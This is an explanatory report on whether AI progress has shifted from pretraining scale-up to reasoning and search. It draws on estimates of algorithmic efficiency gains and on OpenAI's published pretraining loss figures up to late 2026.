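# Whether AI progress now comes from incremental gains in reasoning and search, and what that means for the industry

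## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text and computer code by repeatedly predicting the next piece. From about 2020, the companies that build them improved them mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text, which took more and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations). A few of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability available and are called frontier labs. In late 2024, some researchers and commentators began to argue that this approach had stopped producing large gains, that no equally important idea had replaced it, and that the frontier labs now competed on small improvements in reasoning and search.

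The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel made the clearest early version of the argument in November 2024, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*. No model since OpenAI's GPT-4, released in early 2023, struck him as significantly smarter. Press reports quoted OpenAI employees who had tested Orion, GPT-4's intended successor, and had seen less improvement than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Scores on MMLU, a popular test with questions from law to mathematics, had barely moved. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a strong believer in bigger models, had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had plateaued. Sutskever's remark was the strongest evidence, since the employees were anonymous and a test on which the best models already score high has little room left to show progress.

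Hoel went on to say that the labs had fallen back on search, the mainstay of AI from the 1970s to the 1990s. Search here means generating many possible answers, or many possible steps towards an answer, and keeping the good ones. Hoel's example was AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical olympiad problems, which proposes solutions and then tries to prove or disprove each one by working through possible proof steps. He put o1 in the same family. OpenAI had released it that September as the first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Similar views were widespread by December, when the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported a "new dominant narrative" in which using extra compute at the moment of answering had taken over from building ever larger models.

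Hoel had several complaints about search. It helped in few subjects, with no gain on English language tasks and very little on biology questions. It also needed rapidly increasing amounts of compute. On the chart that OpenAI published with o1, each equal gain in score on a mathematics test required multiplying the compute again. Search had disappointed before, and James Lighthill had explained why in a 1973 report: the number of possibilities explodes as problems grow. Above all, search could not lift a model far beyond its existing abilities, since "you're still fundamentally bounded by the place you started". Hoel argued that anyone who wants a breakthrough in physics should prefer one Einstein to 1,000 physics undergraduates, and that using search is only like adding more undergraduates.

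The objection about compute is weaker than it looks, because pretraining also needed a multiple of the previous compute for each further improvement, and it still drove progress for years. The thought experiment matters more to the argument, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can tell which undergraduate has the right answer. With a verifier (a program, proof checker or model that judges whether a candidate answer is correct), one correct answer in a thousand is enough. The second is that the undergraduates learn nothing from their attempts. But labs can train a model on its successful attempts, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof even during the contest, so that the next search starts from a better model, though only experiments can determine how much better.

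In 2024 Hoel treated the return to search as a reason to expect AI progress to stall, but he has since partly changed his view. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, and Hoel called the result historic in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*. He still wanted to know whether OpenAI had a smarter model or had just searched for longer. The mathematician Xiao Ma had, after all, gotten the same disproof from the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by telling it that a disproof existed and asking it for a few profound ideas to pursue. But one future Hoel now took seriously was that AI would take over whole fields, including mathematics and programming, because their answers are easy to verify or to search for.

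Sutskever, whose remark Hoel had relied on, turned out to hold a different view. In November 2025, by then running his own research company, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, and was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". In the earlier age of research, people tinkered to see what worked. Then came GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Sutskever said the "big breakthrough" of pretraining was realizing that this recipe of scaling up all three was reliable. Companies loved it, he said, because adding data and compute was sure to yield something, whereas spending on research might not. But the data are finite,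 and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

Sutskever thought models lacked the human ability to generalize. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did very well after 100 hours. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". That sounded like a forecast of a stall, so he clarified his view on X within days. He said scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

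So Hoel expected progress to fall well below its earlier rate, and Sutskever expected it to continue without ever producing a system that learns the way a person does. Rapid gains on difficult tests would be evidence against Hoel's view but hardly any against Sutskever's, because he granted from the start that models do very well on such tests. To refute Sutskever, someone would have to use today's methods to build a model that picks up an unfamiliar job from a little experience. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thought Sutskever had been "early" rather than wrong. Lambert argued in October 2026 that models now do so much of the engineering, by writing and running software, that good ideas are starting to be worth more than good execution. He expected this to make experiments much faster but not to change the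 nature of the models dramatically.

### How labs make a model, and where search comes in

Pretraining comes first. The training program has the model predict the next piece of text at every point in a very large body of text. It slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the right continuation a little more likely. The result is a base model, and its average error on text it has not seen is the pretraining loss. Sutskever pointed out two strengths of the method: there is a huge amount of text, and nobody has to think hard about which text to use.

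A base model continues text and is not very good at following instructions. The standard remedy is to train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then on people's judgments of which answers they prefer. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) dates this practice to about 2022. In 2025 labs added another major stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

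In this stage the lab gives the model a problem, say in mathematics or programming, and the model works through thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to reach a solution. An automatic check grades the solution, and the grade becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. Sutskever described this procedure to Patel, along with its main weakness, that the model learns nothing from a long task until it has finished. He expects labs to speed this up with a value function, a running estimate of how well an attempt is going, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously" learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they work things out. The method added so much capability for the money that labs used compute for it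 that they had meant for pretraining. The models of 2025 were about as large as their predecessors but had much longer reinforcement learning runs.

Once a model is in use, people can also use more compute on the same question. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of steps, trying one approach, detecting a mistake and starting over. Or a system can produce many separate candidate answers and compare them, either by taking the most common one or by passing them all to a verifier. Strictly speaking, only this second method is search at answer time. Hoel counted long reasoning as search too. That is defensible, since one chain may contain several abandoned attempts, but it doesn't distinguish an ability the model gained in training from compute used afterwards.

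The later stages all need pretraining. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Sebastian Raschka (2025) described the year's development as dominated by reasoning models, but he still called pretraining the required foundation for everything.

### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

People use the word for a new idea, for a large gain in efficiency, and for the ability to do a kind of task that models could not do before. An advance can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others, and reasoning models are an example.

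As ideas go they were not especially new. Reinforcement learning had beaten the best human Go players years before, users already prompted models to write out their steps, and search goes back decades. On efficiency they did far better. In August 2025 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, probably the model from which OpenAI built o1, would have needed to match o1's scores. As Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains, they fitted an S-shaped curve to test scores against pretraining compute, read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided:

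compute-equivalent gain = (compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1) ÷ (compute GPT-4o actually took)

The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and on the order of 10 across that set and two sets of competition mathematics. A similar exercise on Anthropic's models gave values from 1 to 100, with a central estimate around 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

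Epoch AI examined Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and concluded that roughly half of the gain came from training and half from longer answers. The two factors multiply, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each. Training happens once, whereas users pay for longer answers with every question, and extended thinking made this model write 10 to 20 times as much. Epoch AI called all these estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which model was built from which.

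About a tenth of the benchmarks in the comparison showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better at GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, or at a test of creative fiction, and OpenAI reportedly found an early version of o1 hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing. In competition mathematics, however, reasoning models were plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these systems.

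Small improvements in a model can also make a large practical difference. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, called both "incremental improvements" on earlier models. But with these models, coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for everyday use. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, counts this as one of three turning points within a year.

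Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 37% of its tasks (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9%, it finishes about 90%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so their completion rates depend less sharply on per-step accuracy, but a gain of less than one percentage point per step can still determine whether people trust the agent with the work.

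In this report, a breakthrough is a new method that changes how performance rises with compute or makes a new kind of task possible. An incremental gain is an improvement within a method already in use. Reasoning models were a breakthrough by this definition, at least in mathematics and programming, because they gave labs another way to turn compute into performance. The November 2025 models were incremental, even though they changed programmers' daily work.

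### Four claims in one

Hoel's argument combines four statements, and each of them can be true or false on its own:

1. Pretraining has stalled.
2. The gains since then have come from reasoning and search.
3. Those gains are small.
4. The industry is changing as a result.

Progress in pretraining shows in the loss of successive base models, which labs such as OpenAI measure directly. How smart a chatbot feels is a poor substitute, because later training and longer answers also affect it. Karpathy and Raschka agree that the gains in 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

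It does not follow that the gains were small, though this is the inference people most often make too quickly. *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, by the European think tank CFG, objected that pretraining is only one part of making a model and that the other parts were advancing rapidly. Later measurements favour the objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, examined four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration on three, and attributed it to reasoning models. If these findings are right, Hoel correctly identified where progress would come from but badly underestimated how much there would be.

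Expert opinion does little to settle this, because it can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025 that AI would soon match people across the board, followed by a sudden turn in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Any statement that AI is slowing down or speeding up therefore needs a date.

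The claim about the industry needs separate evidence, because rivals can end up close together for more than one reason. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had left the field with more companies than ideas. If the current approach stalls, he expects the labs to look very similar, with "stupendous revenue" but perhaps no profits, since each will have to work hard to stand out. Yet he described a similar pattern in the business up to then, in which one company produces an advance, the others scramble to produce something like it, and prices fall. To tell whether labs are close together because their advances are small or because large advances are easy to copy, one has to know how long copying takes and what it costs.

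## How much past progress came from a few large ideas

If AI has moved from breakthroughs to small improvements, then breakthroughs should account for much of its progress before 2024. One way to check is to work out how much training compute each new method saved. Epoch AI's figure of about 10 for reasoning models comes from a calculation of this kind. But a single figure can mislead, because a method may save far more in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C):

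new method with compute C ÷ f(C) performs as well as old method with compute C

If f is 4 at C = 10²² operations, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²¹ operations to match the old method's performance at C. A method is scale-dependent when f changes with C.

In Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Training runs also grew about ten-million-fold, and the study found that this growth mattered more than the algorithms did. Because the study fitted a trend to published results, it could not show whether the 22,000-fold gain came from a few large ideas or hundreds of small ones. Gundlach's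 group, based mainly at MIT, set out to explain that gain.

### Small improvements add up to little

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They built a small Transformer with components that are standard today, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. They tested the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the schedule that sets how large the adjustments are, the normalization that keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range, the way the network marks word order, and the formula that each neuron computes. Most of these changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the schedule made almost no difference.

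They also compared whole models with the improvements combined. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward. A Transformer can look back directly at all the earlier text. At the smallest scale, the modern Transformer with all its improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, while multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. The improvements overlap, presumably because some of them solve the same problem, so multiplying a long list of published gains will overstate their combined effect.

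Some advances were too hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from other papers. Mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text, gave a gain of about 2 times. Better datasets gave perhaps 3 times, and better ways of splitting text into pieces about 1.6 times. Including these raises the total from 7.9 to only about 76 (7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6), which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

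### The Transformer's advantage grows with compute

Most of the missing factor appeared when the team varied the size of the models. They trained a series of Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and a series of LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for an older style of Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

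A small difference in exponents has large effects. For the two models to reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio between the two, the compute-equivalent gain, then grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 as the team set a harder target, and they estimated it at about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The Transformer was therefore a breakthrough in the strict sense that it changed how performance rises with compute, while the later improvements hardly changed the exponent.

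The other scale-dependent advance corrected a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published the rule in 2020. Given ten times the compute, a lab that followed it would make its model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, showed that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The error wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the waste grew at larger sizes.

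Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all this to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. They got a total gain of about 3,360 times. Because the separate gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 2.55 | 72% |
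| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 3.53 | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88% of the gain. Epoch AI's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total, and the team suggests that better data, many small innovations or errors in its own exponents could explain the difference.

The total of 3,360 is extrapolated a long way from very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The team had measurements up to 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 compute level is more than 100,000 times that. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The Transformer and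 the Chinchilla correction still supply most of the gain in all of these variations, so their dominance is much better supported than the total is.

A group at the University of Chicago had reached a similar view using a different method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests on a model with 165 million parameters, in which three improvements that work at any size saved a combined factor of 3.5. The group used published work to estimate the Transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times in large training runs. Because they tested only one model size, their experiment supports only the first half of the argument, that improvements which work at any size are modest.

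The Transformer dates from 2017 and the Chinchilla correction from 2022. If these two ideas produced most of a decade's gains in pretraining efficiency, then gaps of a few years between large ideas were normal well before anyone complained of a plateau. That weakens the case that the pattern of progress changed in 2024. It also makes the decade's small improvements look unimportant, though this is partly because the gains are measured in compute saved. Some changes to normalization save little compute but keep large training runs from failing, and the Transformer's advantage is greatest in those large runs.

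### How one idea can look like steady progress

Epoch AI's halving every eight months could come from almost no new ideas, as Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose that the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM in the training runs of 2018 and 100 times as efficient in the much larger runs of 2025, and that nobody improves the algorithm in between. Anyone who compares each year's models with an LSTM will still find that the advantage has grown tenfold, or about 39% a year. That growth would look like a series of discoveries, although it came only from training the same algorithm with more compute.

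Gundlach and colleagues calculated a real case of this, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the reader knows which older algorithm is the baseline.

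Ho, who led the 2024 study, has largely accepted that there is a problem. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he still thought software progress was very fast, with the compute needed for a given capability falling severalfold or more each year. But he warned that the estimates might not measure what researchers had thought, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of 10.

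A lab that tracks its own progress is less prone to this error, because it compares methods only a year or so apart. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and the old 10²⁵ operations, then estimate how many operations the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain from the new methods alone is 2.5 times. The distortion is modest here because compute only tripled, whereas Epoch AI's study covered a ten-million-fold increase.

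Scale dependence also makes good ideas hard to recognize. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefits were not obvious. It became crucial as models grew. A team that can run only small experiments may discard such an idea, though the idea would do little for its small models anyway.

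### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the choice of training text, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest text collection had about 9 billion tokens (pieces of text) from web pages linked from Reddit, while later ones were far larger and filtered by programs that predict which pages will improve a model. They then trained models on combinations of old and new recipes and texts. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because comparing loss on a fixed text would have been unfair between models trained on different data.

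Over six years, better data was worth 12.0 times as much compute, and better models 3.7 times. The two hardly interacted, so their combined gain was about 44 times, with data supplying about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued from experience, without detailed evidence, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

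This is consistent with the finding that the Transformer was the largest single advance. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so a comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out the switch from LSTMs. Later changes to model design were smaller, and their combined gain of 3.7 times over six years fits well with the small gains that Gundlach's group measured.

The main doubt about the 12.0 is again the size of the models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, probably less than a millionth of what a frontier lab uses. They point out that a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large model may do better with as much text as possible, even if most of it is poor. Frontier labs also train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. With strict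 filtering, they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger, less strictly filtered collection. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data (text written by models), which labs use widely. They warn that if synthetic data helps only a little, the main source of pretraining progress could stall, because there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed amount of text.

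Byrnes divides the progress since 2018 more finely. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably contributed less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30% a year. Methods that let models handle long texts were probably very important, but he could not quantify their effect. Getting more work out of each chip takes endless engineering effort, and the gains are limited because no chip can exceed 100% utilization. Another category is better data, including text written by paid human experts and the output of stronger models. The last category is changes that are not really about efficiency, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and image processing.

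Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total. Still, his guesses for algorithms and data multiply to 40, close to the 44 that Patel and Han measured seven months later.

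### What the yearly rates measure

Byrnes disagrees more sharply with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth a factor of about 4 a year. Over the seven years in which Amodei had worked mainly on Transformers, that would compound to a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. For example, a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity might buy many more chips, fall to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data, and recover to 60% through clever engineering. It might then record the recovery as an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times, although the added chips already count as growth in compute.

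Some readers told Byrnes that Amodei may have meant only that the rate had recently reached 4 times a year. Amodei also has access to data that outsiders lack, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. Byrnes's objection is strongest against a constant rate of 4 times a year since 2018 and much weaker against a high rate in the last year or two. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach supports a lower rate for the core algorithms, estimating about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

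Estimates that include everything a lab does to its models come out higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models on a single capability scale and described each model's score as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times, so each year labs needed about a sixth as much training compute as the year before for the same capability. The result depends heavily on k. Using k from one Llama family gives about 4 times a year, using another gives about 20, and the full range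 is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that the rate is the same in small and large training runs, which Gundlach's experiments call into question.

The highest estimate is of how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it tracks the least training compute anyone had used to reach that level so far. The median fall across levels is 16-fold each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. A commenter on the full version of the post thought this too high, and there are reasons to agree. Later models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many of them are reasoning models, which owe part of their scores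 to longer answers. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Training efficiency with data and model size fixed |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times (44 times over six years) | Training compute for a given score on easy tests, small models, 2019 to 2025 |
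| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Efficiency compared with an LSTM as training runs grow, 2012 to 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | Pretraining compute for a given performance, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Training compute for a given capability, all methods and data included |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Least training compute that reaches an earlier level, 2023 to 2025 |

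The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The low ones measure pretraining, some with the data held fixed. The high ones include later training and reasoning, and they cover the years in which reasoning models appeared. Comparing 2.8 times for 2012 to 2023 with 60 times for 2023 to 2025 therefore can't show that progress accelerated.

The best recent evidence from inside a frontier lab is Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, which reported Anthropic's pretraining losses and said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer.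 According to a Chinese account of the disclosures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification on X that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Anthropic did not keep it low by leaving out the later stages. But the figure refers only to "most" models, and a reply to the same post pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

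Kaplan's statement is about the compute in a single training run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A lab may run thousands of experiments to find a method that halves the cost of its next model. The saving counts as algorithmic progress, although the lab used compute to find the method. Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" also includes far more than the design of the network, so progress could be fast overall, as he says, even if Byrnes is right that progress in the core algorithm is slow.

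## Whether pretraining stalled

When Hoel argued in 2024 that AI had reached a plateau, nobody outside the frontier labs could measure pretraining directly. That changed in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December.

A base model does not pick a single continuation of a text. It gives a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, and the loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Then do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

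loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and N is the number of tokens. A correct token with a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 1% adds 4.6, so one token with a very low probability can add more than many tokens with high probabilities.

The formula e^(−loss) turns a loss back into a typical probability, the geometric mean of all the probabilities. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so the typical probability rose from about 40% to 47%. These gains multiply over a long text, so the probability of a typical 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^(100 × 0.15), or about 3 million.

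A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and the lower the model's loss, the smaller the file. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the number of bits needed per token, which on OpenAI's test text is 1.3 for GPT-4 and 1.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the team behind GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression, since a model that predicts unseen text well must have found some structure in it. The team therefore preferred loss to scores on particular tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes the same view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he writes that the field's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

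### Orion and the data shortage

OpenAI released Orion, the model whose testers Hoel had cited, in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. The published losses are consistent with the testers' disappointment. The loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by only 0.037 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, even though the second step took almost twice as long.

GPT-4.5 was nevertheless the best base model OpenAI had released, and nothing overtook it for a year. GPT-4.1, which came out two months later, went back to the level of GPT-4o, presumably because GPT-4.5 was so large and expensive to run. So in 2025 a bigger model still had a lower loss, but the gain was too small for OpenAI to base its main products on that model.

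The other worry was that labs would run out of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a lab that uses 100 times as much compute should use about ten times as much text, and the web doesn't grow nearly that fast. Patel and Han speak of hundreds of trillions of tokens for today's large models. In September 2026, they saw no particular reason to think that synthetic data would fail to fill the gap, though they had not tested it. They also relayed a hopeful observation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like something automated researchers could find by trying out different data and testing the resulting models.

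### OpenAI's losses, model by model

Pachocki published the figures on 22 November 2026. OpenAI measured them on internal code that it had kept out of training. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), lists all the values. The last column here converts each loss into a typical probability.

| Date | Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
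| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37.3% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40.1% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 40.3% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 40.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 41.1% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 41.9% |
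| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 42.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 43.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 45.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 in the next 11 months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

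So Hoel was largely right about the base models that OpenAI was using in its products. But a flat loss doesn't mean that pretraining methods had stopped improving. GPT-4o was much cheaper to use than GPT-4 and was probably smaller. A chart of loss against release date won't show when a lab reaches the same loss with less compute, which is the kind of efficiency gain that researchers such as Gundlach and Ho try to measure. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. He takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never reached a plateau and had only become boring next to reinforcement learning. His reading is fair for 2026 but harder to defend for the two years before.

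METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, quantified the change two days after Pachocki's post. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of the 13 released models against their release dates and fits a line with two straight segments. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model.

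With so few points, the ratio depends heavily on how one draws the lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio also depends on the starting point, because most of the decline in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Starting from GPT-4 would make the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining look even sharper, since the loss fell by only about 0.009 a year from then until GPT-5.2. But the loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when everyone agreed that pretraining was working, and the pace since GPT-5.2 is only about twice that.

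### Why the loss began to fall again

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had trouble with its large training runs and then fixed it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page on the forum LessWrong, assembles the public evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw writes that it was more or less common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then did a few progressively larger runs with compute it had previously lacked a working method to use. The timing fits, since outsiders estimate that a lab's largest runs take three to four months, and gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra at five to six months.

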